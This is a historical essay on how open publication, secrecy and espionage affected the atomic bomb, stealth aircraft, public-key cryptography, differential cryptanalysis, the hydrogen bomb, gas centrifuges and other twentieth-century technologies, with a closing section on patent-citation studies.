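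Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the military to organize work on atomic energy. He thought recent papers, most of them from abroad, showed that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235. The open literature was enough for a physicist to recognize a possible weapon, but not to persuade the Soviet leadership. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the earlier assumption was that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Intelligence about the British and American projects changed that assumption after the German invasion of June 1941.

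### Papers that rivals missed, and one that they used

Ord argues that rivals overlooked two sets of published results that would have helped them greatly: the American letter on neptunium and the Soviet measurements of graphite and heavy water as moderators. He has a good case about Soviet readers of the neptunium letter, who made no use of it until 1943. Spies then told them that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb, and they went back to the letter for details.

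The German case is less clear. According to Ord, German scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, a month after the American letter came out, and had isolated neptunium themselves by May 1941. He doesn't connect the letter with either event, but a German reader may well have got the idea from it.

The same dates give a rough estimate of what Turner achieved by withholding his paper on plutonium. Weart thinks the paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans, but they had the idea about two months after Turner did. British scientists reached it in early 1941. Only the Soviet Union went without it for nearly three years. Even with the idea, the Germans failed to find any plutonium because they lacked a strong enough source of neutrons.

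Weart and Ord only appear to disagree about moderators. Soviet scientists had no reason to pursue graphite, however well they had measured it, while they believed that no reactor could run on natural uranium. In March 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Soviet physicists then reconsidered the layout and almost at once came up with the lattice, which they could have found earlier if they had seen a reason to look.

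Soviet physicists read a paper by Peierls much more attentively, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The published estimates of critical mass had been discouraging. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot's, had calculated 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back into the uranium. Peierls then published his paper on how to do the calculation, after wondering whether he should. He and Frisch based their secret memorandum on it. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same paper to calculate in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They stressed how important the paper had been to them. The German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it.

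Two good physicists, Zeldovich and Khariton, worked out the secret in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum little more than a year after it was written, because Peierls had already published the method. They were working on chain reactions when they read his paper, and the method was what they needed. The neptunium letter, by contrast, was about a problem that Soviet physicists had not yet thought of.

German physicists apparently never made the equivalent calculation for a bomb using fast neutrons. The British interned Heisenberg after the war and secretly recorded him, and Holloway notes that he was still very unclear about how much material a bomb needed when he heard of Hiroshima. Historians disagree about why. He may have known the answer and hidden it, or he may never have tried hard to work it out. Peierls, once his assistant, said that he was bad at arithmetic. It is also uncertain whether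 any German physicist had seen Peierls's paper, since Britain and Germany were at war.

### The German graphite dispute

Weart's largest claim for secrecy concerns the carbon measurement that Fermi withheld at Pegram's request in spring 1940. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed a substantial share of the neutrons. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported these measurements in January 1941. The Germans then abandoned carbon for heavy water, which contains deuterium, a rare heavy isotope of hydrogen. They never got enough heavy water. Weart thinks that if Columbia had published its figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

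The timing supports Ord's argument, because Columbia's figure could have been in print before the Germans did their experiment, giving them reason to distrust a result that disagreed with it. Graphite can contain traces of elements such as boron that absorb neutrons strongly, and Ord suggests that impurities may have caused the error. He adds that scientists with a wrong measurement have trouble seeing any need to repeat it. British scientists made the same mistake, and the Americans later told them about it.

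Later historians, including Mark Walker, have rejected the story of a decisive blunder. They argue that German scientists knew about the impurity problem and that heavy water was chosen because of cost. This contradicts Ord, who says the Germans never discovered their error.

The cost explanation is plausible. By Ord's figures, a heavy-water reactor needed one or two tonnes of uranium, compared with about 50 for a graphite reactor. The American programme also used some 2,000 tonnes of graphite, which had to be much purer than usual. Germany had captured the world's main heavy-water plant, in Norway, although the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it. The Americans came close to ruling graphite out too, so a German decision against it would not be surprising.

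If Walker is right, Columbia's figure would not have revealed an error that the Germans had missed. It might still have affected their costing, because it would have shown that somebody had obtained graphite good enough to use. On this account, secrecy achieved much less than Weart describes. The Soviet paper of 1940 contained a correct figure, by Ord's account, and apparently had no effect in Germany. But this is weak evidence that an American paper would have gone unnoticed too, because the Soviet physicists were pessimistic about graphite.

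Graphite alone would not have given Germany a bomb. German physicists arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war and did not try a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Withholding the carbon measurement may have helped to keep Germany from building a working reactor, but there is little reason to think it prevented a German bomb.

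### What readers could infer from silence

Censorship itself gave information to anyone who noticed it. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German physics journals contained no references to fission. Flerov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. He correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on something secret, and asked Stalin to order an investigation into whether a uranium bomb was feasible. Pais notes that Flerov had already written to the official responsible for science and received no answer.

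Ord tells a similar story in which the clue was that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. He dates it to 1940, but Flerov's letter makes 1942 more likely. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this signal. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but Flerov evidently found too little in the journals to reassure him.

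Flerov could infer from the missing papers that others were at work, but not how they were doing it. The silence probably had a modest effect on Soviet policy. Golovin said only that Flerov's letter may have played some role. On 28 September 1942, five months after Flerov wrote, Stalin ordered a project to study whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Holloway links this order to intelligence about German research. If Germany's scientists noticed the same silence, they did not draw a firm conclusion from it. Heisenberg's first reaction to the news of Hiroshima was to doubt that the weapon was an atomic bomb.

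Even quite specific clues could go unused. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) reprints a March 1944 *Cleveland Press* article by a columnist who had heard about Los Alamos while on holiday in New Mexico. The columnist described the site's location, approximate size and strict security, and named Oppenheimer as its head. He also repeated local talk of tremendous explosions and a rumour about a beam that stopped aircraft engines. The Axis powers seem to have done nothing with the article, which Wellerstein treats as a sign of how lucky the project's security was.

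### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released the Smyth Report. Wellerstein explains in *The Smyth Report* (2017) that this had two purposes. Bush and the chemist James Conant, who proposed the report, thought citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared there would be countless small leaks unless the people who had worked on it had a clear rule about what they could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report, and had to assume that everything else was still secret.

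The security rules allowed the report to include only what was already known, fairly obvious or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics met these criteria more easily than chemistry or engineering, which is one reason the report concentrates on physics. Wellerstein concludes that the report appears to explain how to make an atomic bomb but does not.

Critics at the time argued that the report gave away too many secrets and would help the Soviet Union too much, and the British agreed to publication only under pressure. Ord thinks the report would have greatly helped many programmes, since it covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production. Even without the engineering details, a government starting from nothing could have learned from it which routes were worth funding. The physicist Frank von Hippel calls the report useful for teaching but notes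 that other countries had to fill in the details themselves.

The Soviet Union gained less because spies had already supplied much of the same information. Ord says the report mainly confirmed espionage material that was sometimes unreliable. But it contained one accidental disclosure. The first version mentioned that some fission products had nearly stopped the large reactors at Hanford from working. These products absorb neutrons, an effect called poisoning. The editors removed the sentence from the second version. The Russian translation otherwise followed the second version but included the sentence, so somebody had evidently compared the two. According to Ord, the deletion alerted Soviet scientists to the importance of the problem. That is a reasonable inference, but the translation shows only that they noticed the change, not how much time it saved them.

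### What the Soviet Union gained from spies and from Hiroshima

By one Soviet estimate, espionage produced about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. The table compares Ord's dates for some of the main items with what Soviet scientists could have learned or worked out without spies.

| Information | Reached the Soviets through spies | Available without spies |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs only kilograms of uranium-235 | September 1941 | Zeldovich and Khariton calculated it in 1941 from Peierls's published method |
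| A reactor can run on natural uranium | March 1943 | Smyth Report, August 1945 |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | March 1943 | First step published in June 1940, the rest in the Smyth Report |
| Implosion | March 1945, or October 1944 by Ord's account of the spy Theodore Hall | Omitted from the Smyth Report |
| Detailed design of the implosion bomb | October 1945 | Omitted from the Smyth Report |

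Ord cites a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and depends mainly on Soviet scientists having learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. This assumes that they would not have thought of plutonium themselves in those 29 months, although American, German and British scientists had all done so within a year of each other. It also assumes that Soviet scientists could make good use of the head start.

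The Soviets were slow to use the first intelligence they received. John Cairncross, a British spy, got the MAUD report to Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but nobody acted on it, just as the American committee had at first ignored its copy. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that such good material was a trap. Kurchatov saw the report about a year later and judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. But his project stayed small. In a letter of September 1944, which the Wilson Center has published, he was still pleading with Beria for more support. Holloway estimates that at most about 1,000 people were working on the project in early 1945.

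The later intelligence on bomb design was probably more useful, because Soviet scientists could not have got it from calculation or from anything in print. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, reported that some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously. The neutrons they release would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, which is why plutonium needs implosion. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and had not known about the problem. Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the bomb used on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a near copy. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. A gun-type uranium bomb would have been easier to build, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

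Holloway argues that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, and that they could use the intelligence only because the country already had a strong physics community. Secrecy within the project made the intelligence harder to use. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and some of them attributed his knowledge to remarkable scientific intuition.

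Hiroshima changed the scale of the Soviet effort far more than any of this. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the decision to make the bomb a high-priority industrial project to after the attack, and Stalin established a special committee to run it on 20 August. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium.

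Stalin already had good evidence before Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible. Agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, but it also showed that the weapon was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected and that the United States was willing to use it. Stalin learned all this at once, so although his reaction looks like the effect of learning that a bomb was feasible, we cannot tell how much of it was due to the proof alone.

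The new priority did not solve the uranium shortage. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough, and they did not locate the large deposits in eastern Germany until 1946. Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought it saved a year in building the first reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by everything the spies supplied is also a year.

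## When the key ideas of other technologies became public

The atomic bomb is a single case, and the war determined much of what physicists published about it. Eight other twentieth-century technologies help show which parts of its history were unusual. For stealth aircraft, large rockets, the jet engine and the laser, the key idea was in print before anyone paid for a big project. In three other cases, the people who had the idea kept it secret and somebody else rediscovered it: public-key cryptography, which lets people who share no secret communicate securely; differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking codes; and the hydrogen bomb. For the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, scientists published the early work and governments classified what followed.

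| Technology | Key idea | First open publication | Start of the sprint | First working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft | Ufimtsev's theory of diffraction, by 1962 | 1962 in Russian, 1971 in English | 1974–76 | Have Blue, 1977 |
| Large rockets | Oberth, early 1920s | 1923 | 1930s | V-2, 1942 |
| Jet engine | Whittle, by January 1930 | Patent, early 1930s | 1936 | Test engines 1937, first flight 1939 |
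| Laser | Gould, Schawlow and Townes, 1957–58 | December 1958 | 1959 | May 1960 |
| Public-key cryptography | Ellis 1970, Cocks 1973 | 1976–77 | None | Commercial use from the 1980s |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1988–90 | None | In use at IBM by 1974 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Early 1951 | 1979 | 1950 | 1952 |
| Gas centrifuge | 1919 | 1919, with results from the 1930s | Soviet programme after 1945 | Soviet plants, around 1960 |

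The dates for rockets, jets, the laser and the hydrogen bomb are the ones historians usually give. The two cryptographic ideas had no sprint, because mathematicians needed little more than time and paper to develop them. The visibility claim therefore doesn't strictly apply to them, but they are still evidence about recognition and control.

### Stealth aircraft

Radar detects an aircraft by the waves that bounce back from it, and engineers express the strength of this echo as a radar cross-section. The detection distance varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so for an aircraft to get ten times closer undetected, its echo must be ten thousand times weaker. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, writes that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, adopted this goal in 1974. Absorbent materials helped, but the aircraft's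 shape mattered more, so designers needed a way to predict the echo from a shape before they built it.

Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, had already filled a gap in the theory they needed by finding how to account for the waves that scatter from edges. Ufimtsev (1962) published the theory in Moscow as *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. According to an article in EurAsian Times, the authorities let him publish because they thought the work had no significant military or economic value. In 1971 the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated the book into English and left the translation unclassified.

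Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed's secretive Skunk Works, came across the translation in the mid-1970s. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recalled in his memoirs that Overholser told him the Russian had shown how to calculate the radar cross-section of a wing's surface and of its edge, and how to combine them into an accurate total (quoted in Greenspun, 2016, *History of Stealth Aircraft*). Rich remembered the work as nine years old, but that is the gap between the Russian book and its translation. The theory had been in print for about thirteen years when Overholser found it.

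Lockheed Martin's obituary *Denys Overholser* (2026) credits this discovery with leading to Echo 1, a computer program that modelled an aircraft's radar signature. DARPA's *Stealth* explains that Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, which led the designers to an aircraft made of flat facets. The prototype, Have Blue, flew in 1977 and led to the F-117 stealth fighter.

Both companies in the final contest used Ufimtsev's theory, and it isn't clear that Lockheed depended on it more. Westwick says that the American teams recognized it as a major breakthrough, "especially at Northrop", which lost the contest for the F-117 and later built the B-2 bomber. The idea of an aircraft that radar could hardly see was older than Ufimtsev's book. Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth* describes several earlier American projects, including Convair's Kingfish, whose design work began in 1957. Bahret,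 in *The Beginnings of Stealth Technology*, traces Air Force laboratory research on radar echoes back to the early 1950s. The military had also paid university groups at Michigan and Ohio State to develop the theory of scattering, and Northrop had employed its own radar physicists since the early 1960s. Ufimtsev kept up with the unclassified American papers. He supplied a missing piece of a theory that the Americans already knew well, which helps explain why they could use his work so quickly once somebody noticed it.

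The Soviet Union could easily have kept the book secret, since Ufimtsev worked for its Defence Ministry. Secrecy would probably have delayed the Americans somewhat and left them more dependent on testing models at radar ranges. It is less likely to have prevented stealth aircraft altogether, given how many people were working on the problem and how much the Air Force wanted a solution.

The Soviet Union had the theory first but gained little from it. By DARPA's account, Russia first flew a stealth combat aircraft in 2010 and China in 2011, more than thirty years after Have Blue. One reason is that American aircraft had to get past Soviet radar, so hiding from radar mattered more to the United States. Another is that stealth aircraft were hard to manufacture. Westwick describes how shop-floor workers struggled to form the panels to unprecedented tolerances and to handle radar-absorbing materials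 whose properties changed with temperature and humidity. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier Lockheed aircraft, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium.

The Pentagon moved the stealth programme to its highest level of secrecy in 1976. Soviet analysts had already learned of the programme by 1975 from the American trade press, but the classification still covered the designs and manufacturing methods. The Pentagon did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. Earlier secrecy had nearly kept the winning design out of the programme. DARPA did not invite Lockheed to the original competition because it did not know what the company had done to reduce the radar echo of its spy planes. Lockheed needed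 the CIA's permission to tell DARPA about this work, and then joined on a one-dollar contract.

### Rockets, jets and lasers

Frank Whittle's jet engine became public for much the same reason as Ufimtsev's theory, because the Air Ministry saw no practical use for it. Whittle was a Royal Air Force officer when he applied for a patent in January 1930, so the ministry could have asked for secrecy, as the Admiralty later did for Szilard, but it let the patent appear. Five years later Whittle let the patent lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee and the ministry would not pay it.

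Whittle found private backers in 1936. The same year, Hans von Ohain began work on his own jet engine for the German aircraft maker Heinkel. A Heinkel jet flew in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941. Germany's lead is not strong evidence that the patent should have been kept secret, because von Ohain had reached the idea himself, though how much he owed to Whittle is disputed. The ministry's refusal to fund Whittle for several years is a simpler explanation for the British delay.

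In 1923 Hermann Oberth published a book on how a rocket could leave the atmosphere. The University of Heidelberg had rejected it as a dissertation the year before, and he had no employer who could have stopped him from publishing it. The book inspired a generation of German enthusiasts, including Wernher von Braun, whom the German Army hired in 1932. Von Braun's team first flew the V-2 successfully in October 1942. The American physicist Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 but revealed little about his later work. Anyone could read Oberth's book, but only the German Army spent heavily on large rockets before the war, so the book alone cannot explain why Germany built one first.

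The V-2 came nineteen years after Oberth's book, but the first laser came only seventeen months after its key paper. In December 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published a paper on how to extend the maser, which amplifies microwaves, to visible light. Many of their readers already worked on masers and immediately understood the paper's importance. Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories, operated the first laser, a small device built around a ruby crystal, in May 1960.

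Secrecy slowed one of Maiman's competitors, Gordon Gould. He worked out a design for a laser in 1957 and took it to the company TRG, which won about a million dollars from the Pentagon to develop it. The Pentagon then classified the project, and Gould could not get the security clearance he needed to work on his own idea. Classification did not stop Maiman, who could read Schawlow and Townes's published work.

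### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Among these technologies, public-key cryptography is the clearest case against the visibility claim, because a government had all the main ideas before the public did. A conventional cipher needs a secret key shared by the sender and recipient, and in the 1960s the armed forces had trouble supplying enough keys. James Ellis worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he says it seemed obvious to everyone, including him, that secure communication required some shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative.

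Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its unknown author had suggested that the recipient of a telephone call could add noise to the line while the other person spoke and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered if written messages could also be encrypted without a shared key, and one night in bed he proved that they could.

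Ellis's proof used three enormous public tables. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in one table and sends the result to the sender, who uses it with a second table to encipher the message. The recipient deciphers the message using the third table and the original number. If the tables are big and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards to that number. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to handing out open padlocks that anyone can snap shut on a box and only the owner can unlock. Ellis reported his result inside GCHQ in January 1970. It showed that such a system was possible, but no one could build tables of that size, and he did not know enough number theory to replace them with a formula.

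In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that a colleague described the problem to him in mathematical terms a few weeks after he joined GCHQ. He had studied number theory at Oxford and worked out a solution at home overnight. He thinks it helped that he did not realize how many people had already failed.

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, proposed that the recipient choose two large prime numbers, P and Q, and send only their product, N. The sender raises the message M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder, C. Recovering M requires P and Q, which are very hard to find from N. The recipient finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves remainder 1 when divided by Q − 1. C raised to the power P′ then leaves the same remainder as M when divided by Q. Repeating these steps with P and Q swapped gives M's remainder when divided by P, and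 the two remainders together determine M.

For example, if P is 3 and Q is 5, then N is 15. To encipher the message 2, the sender calculates 2<sup>15</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, and sends 8. To decipher it, the recipient uses P′ = 3, because 3 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Then 8<sup>3</sup> is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The corresponding step for 3 also gives 2, so the message was 2.

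Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, found a different method. His first version, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, required the two sides to transmit three bits for every bit of the message. He later thought of a simpler scheme that gives both sides a shared key. They publicly agree on a number x and a large modulus q. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when x<sup>a</sup> is divided by q. The other chooses a secret number b and sends the remainder for x<sup>b</sup>. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and divides by q again. Both get the same key, the remainder for x<sup>ab</sup>, which an eavesdropper can't easily calculate.

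Researchers outside government reached all of this within a few years. The dates below come from the reference list in Ellis's history.

| Idea | Internal GCHQ report | Public version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3 years 4 months |
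| Agreeing on a key by raising numbers to powers | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 3 months |

The last gap understates the real delay, because Ellis says that Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. The public version of Cocks's method, now called RSA after its three authors, is slightly more general because it lets the recipient choose the power to which the sender raises the message, whereas Cocks always used N. Ellis describes both as variants of the same method.

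The public discovery appears to have been independent. The Department of Defense profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. GCHQ had shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies, so a leak was possible, but there is no sign of one. The evidence for the British work comes from papers that GCHQ itself began to release in December 1997, so *Going to War over Prime Numbers* calls the parallel with academic research astonishing "if authentic and complete".

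GCHQ got very little from its head start. It considered using Cocks's method but decided that the special hardware would cost too much and run too slowly, a decision Cocks thought correct. He had no idea how important the method would become, since hardly anyone outside government then took a professional interest in cryptography. He learned of the rediscovery by chance, from an issue of *Scientific American*. *Personal tales from the virtual crypt*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls the British work a sideshow and says that it was Americans "who made it matter".

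Ufimtsev's theory was published openly, while GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret, but in both cases the institution that first had the idea failed to use it. GCHQ's secrecy achieved little. It may have delayed civilian work on public-key cryptography by a few years, when computers were still too slow and expensive to make much use of it. GCHQ then kept its work secret for another two decades, although the same ideas were publicly available. Academic researchers kept publishing on the subject, despite some government pressure. They also produced a scheme based on the "knapsack problem", which Ellis says GCHQ had not anticipated, although it turned out to be weak.

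### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, secret for much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and published in full. IBM did not explain why its designers had made certain choices. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, revealed that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it.

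An attacker using this method compares the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the secret key into both messages identically, so the key cancels out when the attacker looks only at the difference between them. The cipher then passes the messages through substitution tables called S-boxes, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. In one example from Coppersmith, an input difference can produce only eight of the sixteen possible output differences, and one of those eight turns up for a quarter of the input pairs. The attacker can work out the key by following such patterns through the whole cipher for enough pairs of messages.

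IBM withheld the design criteria after discussions with the NSA. The method worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the United States' lead in cryptography. Parts of it became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a Japanese cipher, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Soon afterwards, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed how to break a version of DES with eight rounds of encryption in a few minutes on a personal computer. The real cipher has sixteen rounds, and Biham and Shamir later estimated that breaking it would take about 160 trillion (2<sup>47.2</sup>) messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith considers this infeasible and credits IBM's precautions.

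Differential cryptanalysis therefore stayed secret for fourteen to sixteen years, although IBM had published a cipher, DES, that contained many clues to it. Some outsiders even worked out several of the design criteria by studying the S-boxes. The secret probably lasted mainly because very few people outside government were trying to break ciphers of this kind in the 1970s. Unlike public-key cryptography, which was a new kind of system that anyone could build on, differential cryptanalysis was a tool for breaking systems, and readers could not recognize the clues in DES unless they already suspected that such a tool existed.

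Withholding it seems to have worked. The Japanese designers whose cipher den Boer broke would have benefited from knowing what IBM knew in 1974, and anyone who could intercept messages in such ciphers had a reason to keep the designers ignorant. But the secrecy damaged public trust in DES. Because IBM would not explain the choices it had made to strengthen the cipher, many people wrongly suspected that it had hidden a weakness there.

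### The hydrogen bomb

The United States committed to building the hydrogen bomb before anyone had found the key idea, which reverses the order that the visibility claim assumes. President Truman ordered the programme to go ahead in January 1950, when nobody knew how to make a practical weapon. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the staged design early in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Governments sometimes start a sprint hoping that the key idea will come, and whatever their scientists then discover is secret from the beginning.

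Soviet physicists reached the American idea in 1954 and tested a weapon in November 1955. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. The design became public in 1979, when an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published an article that the government had tried to stop. Other governments therefore took between three and about seventeen years to reach the idea, and it took twenty-eight years to appear in the open literature.

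These rediscoveries were less independent than those in cryptography. From 1952 every government knew that a hydrogen bomb could work, and each test released debris that other countries could collect and analyse. Historians still debate how much the Soviet and British teams learned from this debris. Even so, finding the key idea seems to have been an obstacle for some countries. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, more than four years before China, but tested a hydrogen bomb fourteen months after China did. Different political priorities may explain some of the delay, but France had the fissile material, the money and an established weapons programme, so not having the idea is a plausible explanation for the rest.

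### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning a gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms collect towards the outside. F. A. Lindemann, to whom Szilard later suggested a pact of secrecy, proposed the principle with the chemist Francis Aston in 1919. American scientists made it work on a small scale in the 1930s and published their results. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) reviews the American programmes from 1934 to 1985. According to Kemp, the United States led at first but abandoned the immature technology in the middle of the Manhattan Project. It later decided that centrifuges could not compete with its existing gaseous diffusion plants. Five years later, American spies learned that Soviet engineers had made important advances.

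One of those engineers was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had held after the war. He returned to the West in 1956 and reproduced his work at the University of Virginia. Around 1960 the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands classified centrifuge research. By then the principle had been public for about forty years, so they could hide only design improvements and the skill of making the machines.

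In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, Wellerstein (2012) recommends another of Kemp's articles as the best account of how the centrifuge, which the wartime project had more or less abandoned, became a leading proliferation concern of the late twentieth century. Centrifuges are a concern mainly because they can enrich uranium in a much smaller plant, and with far less electricity, than gaseous diffusion requires. A gaseous-diffusion plant is so large and conspicuous that a country that knew exactly how to build one might still be unable to afford it or hide it.

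Kemp argues elsewhere that nearly every state could now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He supports this with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. If he is right, classification delayed the spread of centrifuges but no longer keeps most countries from enriching uranium. They must be holding back for other reasons, such as treaties, alliances or a lack of interest.

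Pakistan's centrifuge programme is the best known, but it is weak evidence for Kemp's argument. It began with designs that A. Q. Khan took from a European enrichment company in the 1970s, so it doesn't show what a country could do unaided. It does show that a government willing to steal designs didn't have to rediscover them. To judge Kemp's claim, one has to look at the countries that built working centrifuges from scratch, and at how long they took compared with those that had help.

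### Why some ideas stayed secret

These differences are better predicted by whether someone with the power to stop publication understood the idea's value than by who employed the experts. Ufimtsev worked for a defence ministry and Whittle for an air force, yet both published, while IBM, a private company, kept one of the longest secrets. The NSA understood the value of differential cryptanalysis, and the American government understood the value of a hydrogen bomb design. The Soviet authorities and the Air Ministry could have stopped Ufimtsev and Whittle from publishing, but saw no value in their ideas. GCHQ is the exception, since it kept everything secret by default, including an idea that it could not use.

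This weakens any argument against secrecy that relies on the visible cases. Ufimtsev's theory and Whittle's engine were public partly because officials had failed to recognize their importance. Officials who were better at spotting such ideas would have let fewer of them become public.

A secret with civilian value tends to be harder to keep, because people outside the government work on the same problem. When Cocks solved his problem in 1973, almost nobody else had a use for the answer. Within a few years, banks and computer networks needed encryption, universities had begun to study it, and the idea had become public. The hydrogen bomb had no comparable civilian market. Governments that wanted one rediscovered the design, but no community of academic researchers was trying to rediscover and publish it.

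The need for a large industrial plant matters mostly after an idea becomes public. Anyone with a computer could use the RSA method once it was published, whereas a reader of *The Progressive* in 1979 still had no atomic bomb or nuclear material. Stealth aircraft needed skilled manufacturing on a similar scale, which is one reason the Soviet Union gained so little from Ufimtsev's work. Withholding an idea therefore protects most when using it requires no such plant, but a talented outsider can also rediscover that kind of idea overnight.

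### Why the count is not a rate

Four technologies in the table had key ideas that were public before the sprint, and three had secret ones. The public share, 57 percent, is not a reliable estimate for technologies in general, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample. Choosing different technologies, or a different key idea for each, would also change the count. Stealth, for example, would look less public if we treated a classified manufacturing method as its key idea.

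Selection bias also affects the secret cases. GCHQ and IBM disclosed their work only after outsiders had published the same ideas. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once it is clear that keeping it has no further benefit. The gaps of three to sixteen years therefore describe secrets that failed, and the gaps for successful ones could be much longer. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that after Coppersmith's disclosure, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and Coppersmith chose not to answer.

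## Statistical studies of publication, secrecy and invention

Economists can avoid relying on famous cases by studying thousands of ordinary inventions. Most use patents, because a patent records who invented something, when they applied and which earlier work is related to it. But patents are a biased sample of inventions, since firms often prefer secrecy. *Government Transparency and Innovation* (Trlifaj, 2025) cites a 1994 survey of American laboratories that developed communication equipment. The laboratories said that patents were effective in protecting 26 percent of their products, compared with 47 percent for secrecy and 66 percent for being ahead of competitors.

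### How far inventions rest on papers

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to connect 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research articles. They measured the distance between a patent and an article by the shortest chain of citations, so a patent that cites an article directly is one step from it, and a patent that cites that patent is two steps away. They found that 61 percent of patents led back to an article, typically in two to four steps, and that 80 percent of articles cited at least once led forward to a patent.

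Most patented inventions can therefore be traced through citations to published science. But a chain of citations doesn't show that the inventor needed the article at the end of it, or had even heard of it. And if 80 percent of cited articles eventually lead to a patent, knowing that an article will contribute to technology would barely help a censor pick out the few worth withholding.

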